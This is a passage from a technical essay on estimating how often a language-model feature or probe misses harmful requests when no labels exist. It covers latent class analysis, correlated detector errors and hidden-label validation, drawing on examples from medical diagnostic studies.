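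It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. Walter and Irwig start from the majority opinion. In the running example, a snippet first counts as harmful if at least two of the three detectors flag it. This puts the feature's recall at 69%, the same overestimate that came from the two-of-three composite that included the feature. The next two rounds lower the estimate to 65% and 63%, and further rounds bring it to 60%. Texts with the same pattern have the same probability, so the algorithm only needs the eight counts, however large the corpus is.

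Bayesian fitting starts with a prior distribution for each unknown, which describes the values researchers consider plausible before they see the data. A computer combines these priors with the likelihood to form the posterior distribution and draws thousands of sets of values from it. The spread of recall across these sets gives an interval for the feature's recall.

Bayesian priors are a convenient way to include partial information. Suppose people have labelled 10,000 harmless snippets and the judge wrongly accepted 100 of them. A Beta(101, 9,901) prior for the judge's false-positive rate expresses that evidence, including its uncertainty. But a Bayesian model gives an answer even when the data contain too little information, as with two detectors in one corpus, and that answer largely reflects the priors. Running the model again with different priors shows how much they matter.

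### Two solutions that fit equally well

Every latent class model of this kind has a mirror solution, in which the two classes are swapped. Replacing θ with 1 − θ and exchanging each detector's recall with its false-positive rate leaves every P(x) unchanged. In the running example, the mirror solution has harmful requests in 99% of snippets, a feature with a recall of 0.15% and a false-positive rate of 60%, and equally poor results for the judge and the keyword rule.

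Statisticians call this label switching. It is easy to notice in a single result, but a Bayesian program may move between the two solutions as it draws samples, and averaging samples from both gives meaningless rates. The usual remedy is to require at least one detector to have a Youden's index above zero, meaning that it flags texts with the concept more often than texts without it. The prevalence formula above already gives the solution in which all three indices are positive.

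A stricter rule, that both error rates must be below 50%, can exclude real detectors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) describes a small language model judge that accepted 88% of correct items on one benchmark but also accepted 79% of incorrect ones. The rule would exclude this judge's true error rates, even though its verdicts carry some information.

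Even after the labels are fixed, the classes may not match the written definition of a harmful request. The model divides texts into the two groups that best explain the agreement between the detectors, without using that definition. If all three detectors respond to violent language instead of harmful requests, the estimated recall is recall for violent language. Pepe and Janes make the same objection in medicine, where the method can yield a precise sensitivity for a disease that nobody has defined. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), the published version of their paper, says that researchers need a clear clinical definition of the disease to justify the model.

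### Small counts and enriched samples

At 1% prevalence, nearly all texts have the pattern in which no detector flags them, and few have the patterns that determine recall. A random sample of 1,000 snippets from the running corpus would contain about seven that both the judge and the keyword rule accept. It would probably contain none that the feature and the keyword rule flag but the judge rejects. In that case, the estimate of the judge's recall would be about 100% or would depend on the prior.

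The margin of error on the feature's recall depends mainly on how many snippets both other detectors accept. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) recommends about 100 positive examples to measure an automated scanner's sensitivity, and warns that these may be hard to find when the problem is rare. In the running example, getting 100 snippets that both the judge and the keyword rule accept would take a random sample of about 15,000 snippets. The 95% margin of error on the feature's recall would then be roughly 10 percentage points.

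In the X-ray study, each radiologist's estimated sensitivity rests on about 50 of the 1,692 X-rays, those that the other two radiologists marked positive. Walter and Irwig report standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points. The simple formula for a proportion gives six or seven points, but even that means a 95% margin of error of about 13 points.

For features, this difficulty comes mostly from the cost of running the judge. The feature and the keyword rule can run on the whole corpus, but the judge may be too expensive for that, in which case the researcher may want to oversample the texts on which the feature fires. Suppose the judge reads all 7,500 firing snippets and 7,500 random silent ones. The sample contains 6,000 harmful requests that the feature catches and only about 30 that it misses, so an unweighted latent class analysis gives a recall of 99.5%.

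The model's fit would not reveal this mistake, because choosing texts by the feature's output does not make the detectors' errors dependent. The model still fits perfectly and gives the correct error rates for the judge and the keyword rule. With inverse-probability weights, each silent snippet counts about 132 times, and the recall returns to 60%. The margin of error also has to be calculated with these weights, and it now depends on about 30 misses.

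Choosing texts because at least one detector flagged them also makes the detectors' errors dependent. If a harmful request is in such a sample but neither the judge nor the keyword rule flagged it, the feature must have fired on it. An unweighted model with independent errors would therefore have the wrong form as well as the wrong proportions. Weights fix both problems, provided that texts with no flags also have a known, nonzero chance of selection.

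### Two detectors in two corpora

Researchers who have only two detectors can estimate error rates by running both on two corpora. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that this works if the concept is more common in one corpus than in the other, and if each detector's recall and false-positive rate are the same in both corpora.

In corpus A, the feature fires on a share p = e + θJ of texts, and the same formula holds in corpus B with a different θ. Subtracting one from the other gives

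pᴮ − pᴬ = (θᴮ − θᴬ)J

The second detector gives another equation of this form, and the covariance of the two detectors in each corpus gives two more. These four equations determine the two prevalences and the two J values, which in turn determine the recalls and false-positive rates. The method fails if the prevalences are equal, because the first two equations then contain no information, and its estimates are imprecise if the prevalences are close.

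Hui and Walter illustrated the method with two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a sanatorium. They estimated prevalences of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and false-negative rates of 3.4% for the Mantoux test and 3.1% for the Tine test. Among 362 patients in the sanatorium study with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test missed 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, but because the confirmed patients came from the sanatorium study, they don't show whether the tests also missed about 3% of infections in the school district.

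A language model feature is unlikely to have the same recall in two corpora. A corpus with many harmful requests, such as a queue of user-reported conversations, probably contains different kinds of harmful requests from ordinary traffic, as well as more of them. Suppose 20% of snippets in the queue contain a harmful request, and 90% of these requests are blunt, compared with 60% in the ordinary corpus. The feature fires on 95% of blunt requests and 7.5% of indirect ones, so its recall is 60% in the ordinary corpus and 86% in the queue. If the judge has the same error rates in both, the method gives the following results.

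| | Ordinary corpus | Queue | Hui–Walter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 1% | 20% | 0.7% and 19.7% |
| Feature's recall | 60% | 86% | 87% |

The single estimate is close to the recall in the queue but is almost useless as a guide to recall in the ordinary corpus, which is what matters to a company screening its traffic. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) found the same tendency in simulations, where the estimate was biased towards the sensitivity in the population with more disease because most of the diseased cases came from there. The model has six equations and six unknowns and fits these counts exactly, so the researcher would see no sign of the problem in the fit.

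The judge's error rates can also differ between corpora, as Ameur and colleagues warn. If the feature's recall is 60% in both corpora but the judge's specificity is 97% in the queue instead of 99%, the estimate is 55%.

Probes can vary even more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested whether probes could predict when a model would output a certain marker. One probe direction had an AUC of 0.93 on one benchmark, meaning it scored a random positive case above a random negative one 93% of the time. On another benchmark, the same direction did worse than chance. A probe whose ranking changes that much is unlikely to have the same recall on both benchmarks at a fixed threshold, although AUC does not measure recall directly.

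Dividing a single corpus into subgroups could make equal recall more plausible. Hui and Walter suggest subgroups such as men and women, and texts could be divided by month or by group of users. The subgroups need different prevalences but the same mix of blunt and indirect requests, and it isn't obvious how to find them without labels.

One could also divide the corpus by the keyword rule, since harmful requests make up 59% of the snippets it accepts and only 0.3% of those it rejects. The two-corpus method would then be equivalent to the three-detector model, because requiring the feature and the judge to have the same error rates in both groups is the same as assuming that their errors are independent of the keyword rule's.

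### A study of river blindness tests

*Assessing diagnostic accuracy of onchocerciasis rapid diagnostic tests* (Norman, Bassabi-Alladjie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report such an analysis. It evaluates three rapid blood tests for exposure to the parasite that causes river blindness. Health programmes use such tests to decide when an area can stop mass treatment, and the World Health Organization (WHO) asks for a sensitivity of at least 89% and a specificity of at least 99.8%. No gold standard exists, because the traditional method of looking for parasites in skin samples misses many light infections.

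The study pooled data from Mozambique, Ghana and Benin. Of 3,057 people enrolled, 3,040 had a valid result on at least one test and 2,743 had valid results on all three. The model let prevalence differ between countries but assumed the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere. This combination of the three-detector and Hui–Walter designs gives 21 equations for nine unknowns. Invalid results were treated as missing, and people with missing results were kept in the analysis, so someone with two valid results still contributed to the estimates.

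Norman and colleagues fitted the model with three sets of priors for the established test, SD BIOLINE. One came from the manufacturer's figures, one from earlier field research, and one contained no outside information. The two new tests, GADx and DDTD, had uninformative priors in all three fits.

| Estimated sensitivity | Manufacturer's priors | Field priors | No outside information |
|---|---|---|---|
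| SD BIOLINE | 90.1% | 87.0% | 92.7% |
| GADx | 92.4% | 92.0% | 92.8% |
| DDTD | 87.6% | 86.6% | 88.4% |

The estimates for the new tests hardly changed, but SD BIOLINE met the 89% requirement under two sets of priors and not under the third. Across all the models, the probability that it met the requirement ranged from 5% to 96%. Norman and colleagues therefore advise more caution about this test than about the other two. Reporting only one set of priors would not have shown that the result depends on them. All estimated specificities were between 97.7% and 99.0%, so no test came close to the WHO's requirement.

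They also argue that a failure of conditional independence would probably make the tests look better than they are. All three tests detect the same kind of antibody, so a person with very little of it might test negative on all three. The conclusion that no test is specific enough would therefore still hold, but the estimated sensitivities are upper limits. They did not try to model the dependence because three tests provide too little information for it.

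They also decline to estimate sensitivity separately for Benin. At its estimated prevalence of 0.8%, about eight of the 948 people enrolled there had been exposed, so the result would mostly have reflected the prior. A feature study at 1% prevalence can avoid this problem with a large enough corpus, because the number of texts with the concept matters, not their share.

With informative priors, the 95% interval for prevalence in Mozambique is 9.4% to 11.7%, a margin of just over one percentage point on each side. Only 409 people enrolled there, so the margin would be about three points even if their true status were known. Some of the precision must come from elsewhere in the model, and the paper should explain this more fully. Its code and model files are public, so other researchers can look for the reason.

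Ngwewondo, Mbah and colleagues (2026) had less data. In *Molecular, parasitological and clinical diagnosis of female genital schistosomiasis*, they used an EM algorithm to fit the three-test model to results from 143 women, although their sample-size calculation called for 192. The model has seven unknowns, and there were on average 18 women for each of the eight possible patterns of test results.

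### Uses on features and probes

No published study appears to have used latent class analysis to estimate the recall of a language model feature or probe. But the method is common in related work, and a few studies come close to this use.

*Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) attached classifiers to the intermediate layers of a neural network and combined their outputs with the Dawid–Skene model. This model estimates each classifier's error rates, but the paper uses these estimates to improve the combined prediction, not to measure how often a classifier misses something.

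In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) studied probes that classify statements as true or false in 15 open models. They decided against estimating error rates from agreement because the available methods usually assume independent errors and fail when models share errors. Instead, they gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, whatever the truth is. This gives a minimum rate of shared errors without labels, but it does not give recall. The method also requires an opposite for every text, and a harmful request has no natural opposite.

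Researchers have gone further with language model judges. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, use three or more AI annotators in place of human labels in social science, for example to study how the tone of political advertisements relates to other variables. Their method first estimates each annotator's recall and false-positive rate from agreement, then converts a verdict x into

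(x − e) ÷ (q − e)

Applied to a single text, the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a value that equals the true label on average, though not in each case. Several annotators' values are combined to make the result less sensitive to errors in the estimated rates.

Their main change to the older model is to let error rates vary with measured properties of the text, such as its length or its embedding. The annotators' errors then need to be independent only among texts with the same properties. For example, if an embedding separates blunt harmful requests from indirect ones, a researcher could estimate a feature's recall on each kind and average the results, even when every detector does better on blunt requests. Each estimate requires enough texts that at least two detectors flag, and those are scarcest for the indirect requests that all the detectors tend to miss.

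The Dawid–Skene model is much harder to fit when judges give scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, as they often do. For the 11-point relevance scale in Anthropic's corpus search, it would need 110 rates per judge instead of two. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) proposes a model that needs far fewer because it treats the scores as ordered, and proves that Dawid–Skene requires several times as many texts for the same accuracy. The *AGORA* model is designed to rate the quality of texts, so it doesn't estimate recall. For measuring a feature's misses, it is simpler to fix a cutoff in advance and convert each score to a yes or no.

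## When the detectors make the same mistakes

Latent class analysis recovers the feature's true recall in the running example because the three detectors err independently. Real detectors, however, often fail on the same texts. In the counts, a harmful request that all of them miss looks like a harmless snippet, and a harmful request that only one catches looks like a false positive.

### Why detectors miss the same texts

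Some texts are easy for every detector. A request that openly asks how to poison someone contains words from the keyword list and leaves a judge little to interpret. The same request is harder for all the detectors when it is phrased as a euphemism or a story. This is also true of hate speech. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that current models flag explicit hate fairly well but have far more difficulty with implicit hate. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) attributes this to sarcasm and metaphor, which convey hostility without profanity.

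Many features respond to particular words rather than to meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested whether autoencoder latents in GPT-2 distinguish between senses of the same word. Depending on the layer, 18% to 32% of active latents did not, and an autoencoder with four times as many latents did no better. Such a feature probably misses mostly the same examples as a keyword rule. GPT-2 is a small, old model, so the share may differ in current models.

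Judges also share mistakes, perhaps because developers train them on much the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the team allowed for models from the same company. A better judge makes fewer mistakes, but other good judges are more likely to make the same ones.

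### An example with explicit and implicit requests

Suppose half of the 10,000 harmful requests in the invented corpus are explicit and half are implicit. Each detector has the same overall recall as before, but all three have higher recall on explicit requests than on implicit ones.

| Recall | Explicit | Implicit | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| Judge | 98% | 92% | 95% |
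| Keyword rule | 95% | 45% | 70% |

Within each half, the detectors' errors are independent. We also ignore false positives for now, as if people had removed them. The number of harmful requests that both the feature and the keyword rule find is then

5,000 × 0.95 × 0.95 + 5,000 × 0.25 × 0.45 = 5,075

If their errors were independent overall, they would share only 4,200. The other combinations work the same way.

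| Reference | Harmful requests it contains | Feature fires on | Estimated recall (true value 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 7,000 | 5,075 | 73% |
| Judge | 9,500 | 5,805 | 61% |
| Both the judge and the keyword rule ("all") | 6,725 | 4,940 | 73% |
| Either of them ("any") | 9,775 | 5,940 | 61% |

Three-detector latent class analysis also gives 73%. It estimates that the corpus contains only about 8,120 harmful requests and puts the keyword rule's recall at 85% instead of 70%. It also attributes about 1,600 false positives to the judge, which has none in this example. These are harmful requests that only the judge found. The latent class model still fits the counts exactly.

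A formula shows where the error comes from. Let r be the feature's recall on a given kind of request and q the reference's recall on the same kind. R and Q are their overall recalls. Then

estimated recall = R + Cov(r, q) ÷ Q

where Cov(r, q) is the covariance across kinds of request, weighted by how common each kind is. With two equal halves, it is a quarter of the product of the two differences in recall. For the keyword rule, that is 0.70 × 0.50 ÷ 4 = 0.0875, and dividing by 0.70 gives an error of 12.5 percentage points. The judge's recall differs by only 6 points between the halves, so the error is 1.1 points.

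Adding detectors with the same weakness makes the estimate worse. For example, adding a classifier with recalls of 95% and 50% on the two halves to the "all" composite raises the estimate from 73% to 82%. A single reference that does well on both halves is better than several detectors with the same weakness. But people still have to remove the judge's false positives, or the estimate falls to 30%.

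Shared false positives instead lower the estimated recall. Suppose the corpus contains 5,000 harmless snippets of crime fiction, and the judge accepts 60% of them, the keyword rule 80% and the feature 10%. This adds 2,400 snippets to the "all" composite, and the feature fires on only 240 of them. If all other errors were independent, the estimated recall would be 46%. With both the crime fiction and the implicit requests, the two errors would offset each other and the estimate would be 56%, so a plausible estimate is not evidence that the detectors' errors are independent.

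### Adding judges or asking one judge repeatedly

How much a panel of judges adds depends on ρ, the average correlation between their errors. A panel of n judges carries about as much information as

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. As the panel grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.4 no panel is worth more than 2.5 independent judges.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. The Dawid–Skene model and accuracy-weighted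 voting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar result on legal questions, where a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%.

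Judges from different companies can still make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Each picked the better of two responses 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07. Adding five open models to six leading ones raised the panel's equivalent from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. This supports combining different kinds of detector, but the open models were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models.

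Asking one judge many times adds even less, because a judge that gets an item wrong usually gets it wrong every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* collected 52,500 verdicts from seven open models on whether an answer matched a reference answer. Each model judged each of 250 items ten times under each of three prompts, at a setting that lets its output vary. On the 150 items split evenly between correct and incorrect answers, the correlation between verdicts on the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.8, ten verdicts are worth 1.22 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.25.

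Because the ten verdicts on an item are often unanimous, a latent class model that assumes independence estimates that the judge rarely errs. In all 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset, the latent class model's 95% interval for the judge's false-positive rate excluded the value calculated from human labels. It also underestimated the sum of the judge's two error rates every time, by a median of 31 percentage points.

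The paper proposes a beta-binomial model instead. Each item has its own probability π of acceptance, drawn from a beta distribution:

π ~ Beta(ms, (1 − m)s), with s = (1 − ρ) ÷ ρ

Here m is the judge's recall for items that should be accepted and its false-positive rate for the others. Given π, the verdicts on an item are independent. With at least five verdicts per item, the model can estimate ρ, the prevalence and the error rates in nearly all cases.

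On the evenly split items, the new model's intervals for the false-positive rate contained the true value in 19 of 21 settings, but they were 53 percentage points wide on average. Intervals that wide would be useless in the running example, where even an error of 0.2 points in the false-positive rate changes the recall estimate substantially. The model also removed little of the bias in simulations with a correlation of 0.9.

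### Models that allow dependence

The most direct way to model shared errors between different detectors is to add a covariance γ for a pair of them:

P(a and b both flag a text | concept present) = qₐqᵦ + γ

For the feature and the keyword rule in the example, this is 0.42 + 0.0875 = 0.5075. Spencer (2008) reviews this and other approaches in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* The covariances add more unknowns than the equations can determine. With three detectors, all seven equations are needed before any covariances are included. Four detectors leave six spare equations, but they form six pairs, and each pair can have one covariance among texts with the concept and another among texts without it. Researchers therefore have to set most of the twelve covariances to zero.

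The Gaussian random effects model needs fewer unknowns. It gives each text a hidden value u, drawn from a standard normal distribution, which makes all detectors more or less likely to flag it:

P(detector k flags a text | d, u) = Φ(βₖd + σd u)

Here d is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest, so β and σ take different values in the two groups. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a probability. If σ is zero, errors are independent. Averaged over all values of u, a detector's recall is

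qₖ = Φ(βₖ₁ ÷ √(1 + σ₁²))

With σ₁ = 1.5, a feature with a recall of 60% would fire on 97% of requests one standard deviation easier than average and on 15% of those one standard deviation harder. This suits a concept whose examples range gradually from blunt to veiled. However, the standard model uses the same σ for every detector, while in the example, whether a request is explicit affects the judge much less than the feature.

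The finite mixture model assumes that every detector flags a certain share η of the texts with the concept, and that errors on the rest are independent:

qₖ = η + (1 − η)wₖ

where wₖ is the detector's recall on the harder texts. If η is 50% and the feature fires on 20% of the harder requests, its recall is again 60%. The model likewise assumes that no detector ever flags a certain share of the texts without the concept.

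### Different models can fit the same counts

In *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, Albert and Dodd (2004) warned that estimated error rates depend on the form of dependence a researcher assumes. According to a summary by the US National Institutes of Health, it is generally "nearly impossible" to distinguish competing models from the data. The invented corpus is an extreme case because its counts fit two models equally well: one with 10,000 harmful requests, shared misses and a feature recall of 60%, and one with 8,120 harmful requests, independent errors and a feature recall of 73%.

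Erosheva and Joutard found a similar problem in real data in *Estimating Diagnostic Error without a Gold Standard*. They analysed six chlamydia tests on 4,583 women. The model with independent errors fitted badly. The Gaussian random effects and finite mixture models had the same number of unknowns and scored nearly the same on one measure of fit (48.6 and 48.7), though another measure favoured the Gaussian model. For the GenProbe test, the Gaussian model gave a sensitivity of 78% and the finite mixture model 89%, so the estimated false-negative rate was 22% under the first and 11% under the second. Like Albert and Dodd, they advise reporting estimates from several models.

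But several models can also agree and all be wrong. In *Latent Class Analysis*, Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021) simulated studies of schistosomiasis using five tests with sensitivities of 60% to 95% and specificities of 45% to 99%. They varied the sample size (250 or 1,000 people), the prevalence (8% or 40%), the share of people whose true status was known (none, 20% or 50%) and the form of dependence (none, Gaussian or finite mixture). They generated 128 data sets for each of the 36 combinations and fitted all three models to every data set.

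The estimates were worst when the sample had 250 people, the prevalence was 8%, the dependence was Gaussian and nobody's true status was known. Depending on the test, the average error in sensitivity ranged from about 40 percentage points too low to 20 too high. In one data set, the Gaussian model estimated the prevalence at 37.5%, even though it was the correct model. The three models tended to agree in this setting. Only about 20 people per sample were infected, which explains part of the difficulty, but at low prevalence even samples of 1,000 could give unreliable estimates.

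Knowing how the tests work can help researchers choose a model. In *Different latent class models were used and evaluated for assessing the accuracy*, Asselineau, Paye and colleagues (2018) had results from 623 patients on five tests for campylobacter, a bacterium that often causes gastroenteritis. The tests were a culture, a genetic test and three tests for the bacterium's antigens. Because the antigen tests might share errors, the team compared a model with independent errors, one with a random effect common to all five tests, and one with a random effect for the antigen tests only.

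The independent-errors model predicted that 34 patients would be positive on all five tests, but 41 were. Overall tests of fit rejected this model and the one with a common random effect. The antigen-only model passed narrowly, but two pairs of diagnostic tests still showed dependence it did not explain. It estimated the sensitivity of culture at 82%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 90%, and that of two antigen tests at 97% and 99%. The estimates changed little when the team left out each antigen test in turn.

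This analysis is more convincing than a search for the best-fitting model because there is a biological reason for the extra term. Someone evaluating a feature could similarly add a term for two judges from the same company. But all five tests might miss a stool sample with very few bacteria, and the antigen-only model does not allow for that. Likewise, a feature, a keyword rule and both judges could all miss an implicit request.

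### Whether the inferred class is the concept

A more basic objection is that the inferred class need not be the concept. Spencer, who extends a result that Uebersax published in 1988, shows that this mismatch tends to make detectors look too accurate. Let β be the feature's miss rate within the inferred class and α its false-positive rate outside it. Let m be the share of texts with the concept that fall outside the inferred class. If the concept reveals nothing more about the detectors' results once the inferred class is known, then

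true miss rate = (1 − m)β + m(1 − α)

A useful feature is inactive more often outside the inferred class than inside it, so 1 − α is larger than β. The true miss rate is therefore at least as high as the inferred one.

Spencer cites two studies in which the estimates could be checked against the truth. One is the study of three hearing tests on 666 people that Pepe and Janes analysed. In the other, researchers asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about bad grades and compared their answers with official records.

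| | True miss rate | Latent class estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Hearing test 2 | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Hearing test 3 | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| "Did you ever receive a grade of D or F?" | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| "Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade?" | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| "What was the worst grade you ever received?" | 25.0% | 1.2% |

The table shortens the wording of the questions. Graduates who had forgotten a bad grade or wanted to hide it probably failed to report it however the question was worded. The inferred class was therefore closer to "graduates who admit to a bad grade" than to "graduates who had one". For two of the questions, the model found almost none of the misses.

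Asselineau and colleagues reply that the method is meaningful when the condition being tested for has an unambiguous definition and the tests respond to it directly, such as by detecting a bacterium's antigens or DNA. This could be true of a feature for Arabic script, but hardly of one for harmful requests. Another reply is that an underestimate of the miss rate can still be useful. If a feature misses at least 27% of harmful requests, a company might reject it without knowing the exact figure. But this relies on Spencer's condition. In the crime fiction example, the inferred class includes many harmless snippets on which the feature correctly doesn't activate, so the inferred miss rate is higher than the true one.

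### Looking for shared errors

With at least four detectors, researchers can check whether any pair agrees more often than the fitted model predicts. Asselineau and colleagues calculate the correlation that the model leaves unexplained for each pair. Koukounari and colleagues use the two-by-two table of a pair's results and calculate, for each cell,

N(p − p̂)² ÷ p̂

where N is the sample size, p the observed share and p̂ the predicted one. As a rule of thumb, a value above 4 suggests a poor fit. Another check is to add a correlation term and test whether the fit improves. The authors of *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* looked for correlated errors between laboratory methods and found no convincing evidence of them, so detectors don't always share errors.

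Many researchers skip these checks. *Latent Class Models in Diagnostic Studies When There is No Reference Standard* (2014) reviewed 64 studies and found that most assumed independence and many reported nothing a reader could use to verify the model.

The standard tests of fit are also unreliable when many patterns of results are rare. Asselineau and colleagues found that, with data like theirs, tests with a nominal error rate of 5% would reject a correct model between 0.2% and 11.6% of the time. They instead simulated 500 data sets from each fitted model and checked whether the model fitted the real data unusually badly compared with the simulated data.

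A study of a feature is likely to have a different problem: in a corpus of a million snippets, a test could reject the model because of even slight dependence between detectors among the harmless texts, although dependence among the 10,000 harmful requests matters most for recall. Researchers should therefore look mainly at the texts that at least two detectors flag.

If people have removed the false positives, capture–recapture can also reveal shared misses. In the explicit and implicit example, the estimated total is 8,280 harmful requests when the feature is paired with the keyword rule, but 9,820 or 9,890 when either is paired with the judge. The lower estimate shows that the feature and the keyword rule share the most misses. A log-linear model with a term for each pair then gives a recall of 59%.

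### Labelling some of the texts

Labels for even a small share of the texts can reduce the reliance on assumptions about dependence. The model uses the labelled and unlabelled texts together:

log L = Σ log P(x, c) over labelled texts + Σ log P(x) over unlabelled texts

Here x is a text's pattern of results and c is its label. P(x, c) is the part of the latent class formula for texts with that label, and P(x) is the sum of the parts for the two labels. Labels also tie the inferred class to the written definition of the concept.

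According to the National Institutes of Health summary of a later paper by Albert and Dodd, gold-standard results for a small percentage of cases were enough to make the estimated error rates insensitive to the assumed dependence. Adding known labels also greatly improved the estimates in simulations by Koukounari and colleagues. When the true status of 20% of people was known, the average error in sensitivity was at most about 10 percentage points, even in small samples with Gaussian dependence. Having labels mattered much more than which model the team fitted.

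In the study of repeated verdicts, labelling 10% of items reduced the average error in estimated prevalence from 12 percentage points to 3 in the settings where the judge did better than chance. The labelled items were chosen to have nearly the same share of correct answers as the whole set, so a random sample would have helped somewhat less. The labels didn't improve the classification of the remaining items. Like prevalence, a feature's recall is a rate across many texts, so labels could help to estimate it even if they can't identify each miss.

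The conditions in these studies were much more common than harmful requests at 1% prevalence. A random sample of 1,000 silent snippets would contain only about four misses, so labeling snippets for which the rival models' predictions differ is more efficient. In the running example, the judge alone accepts 11,745 snippets, including false positives. The independent-errors model implies that 2.6% of these are harmful, but the true share is 16%. In a random sample of 200, a reader would expect to find about 33 harmful requests, rather than the 5 the model implies. Reading the sample would take an afternoon and be enough to reject the estimate of 73%.

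If people label a random sample from every pattern of detector results, stratified weighting gives the recall without modelling the dependence between detectors. Of the 4,000 misses, 3,835 are easy to find this way because they are among the roughly 18,600 silent snippets that the judge or the keyword rule accepts. The other 165 are among about 974,000 snippets that all three detectors reject. Ignoring them would raise the estimated recall only from 60% to 61%, but the error is this small because the judge has 92% recall on implicit requests. If the judge detected only 40% of implicit requests, all three detectors would miss about 1,240 harmful requests, and ignoring these would raise the estimate to 68%.

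## Testing the estimators where the truth is known

Researchers can rarely check a method's assumptions on a concept without labels, but they can test the method on a concept that has labels. They hide the labels, estimate the feature's recall as they would in practice, and compare the estimate with the true recall.

### The hidden-label test

1. Choose a feature, a threshold and a concept with trustworthy labels. Use all the labels to calculate the feature's true recall.
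2. Hide the labels. Give each method only what it would have in practice, such as the outputs of the feature and the other detectors, plus labels for the few texts that its sampling plan selects.
3. Record the estimated recall and its 95% interval.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times with new random samples. Calculate the average error and the coverage, which is the share of intervals that contain the true recall.
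5. Repeat the whole test with other features and concepts.

Coverage matters because a method can be nearly right on average and still give intervals that are too narrow. In the running example, a random sample of 1,000 silent snippets contains four misses on average. If the judge checks a sample of this size, the approximate margin given earlier, 1.96 × R(1 − R) ÷ √k, produces intervals that contain the true recall of 60% only about 89% of the time. Most failures occur when the judge finds one miss or none, which makes the recall estimate too high. Intervals based on the exact distribution of the number of misses contain the true recall about 96% of the time.

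Researchers should decide before the test how large an error they will accept and choose the feature on separate data. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), Klotz, Dantas and colleagues point out that a larger autoencoder offers more latents to choose from, which inflates the score of the best match. They therefore subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder gets with the same matching procedure.

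An estimator that passes the test on one concept may still give poor estimates on another. When a judge's calibration data don't cover the target, Ameur and colleagues recommend reporting a range of possible values instead of a single corrected figure. The same caution applies when an estimator that works for an Arabic script feature is then used on a deception feature.

### Where to find known labels

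Researchers can build artificial activations by adding up directions they chose, so they know which concepts are present in each one. They can generate millions of examples in minutes and decide how common each concept is. But these activations don't come from text, so a judge can't read them and a keyword rule can't search them. Researchers have to simulate those detectors' errors or use several autoencoders and probes as the detectors. The second option would at least produce shared misses that nobody designed.

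Spelling tasks such as the first-letter test use a real language model and have perfect labels for any amount of text, which makes them good for testing how a method handles absorption. But a simple rule can detect the first letter without error, and nobody disagrees about what it means, so we learn little from these tasks about judges that make mistakes on vague concepts.

Annotated corpora contain real language and vaguer concepts, but their labels have errors too. Suppose annotators find every harmful request in the invented corpus but also mark 0.5% of the harmless snippets as harmful. The "true" recall computed from their labels would be 40%, so if a method correctly estimated recall at 60%, its estimate would appear 20 points too high. Before the test, researchers should recheck the texts that are labelled positive but do not activate the feature. In this example, most of those labels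 would be errors.

A person or a language model can also write texts to contain the concept. *AxBench* (2025) used synthetic passages to compare ways of detecting 500 concepts, and found that several supervised methods did significantly better than autoencoder features. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, reports 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it for training on each concept, and 36 of each for testing. With 36 positive texts, a measured recall of 60% has a margin of error of 16 percentage points, though the average over all 500 concepts is much more precise.

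Half of these test texts contain the concept, a far larger share than in ordinary text. Researchers could lower the share to 0.2% by using the test texts written for the other 499 concepts as negatives, but some of those would contain the concept by accident.

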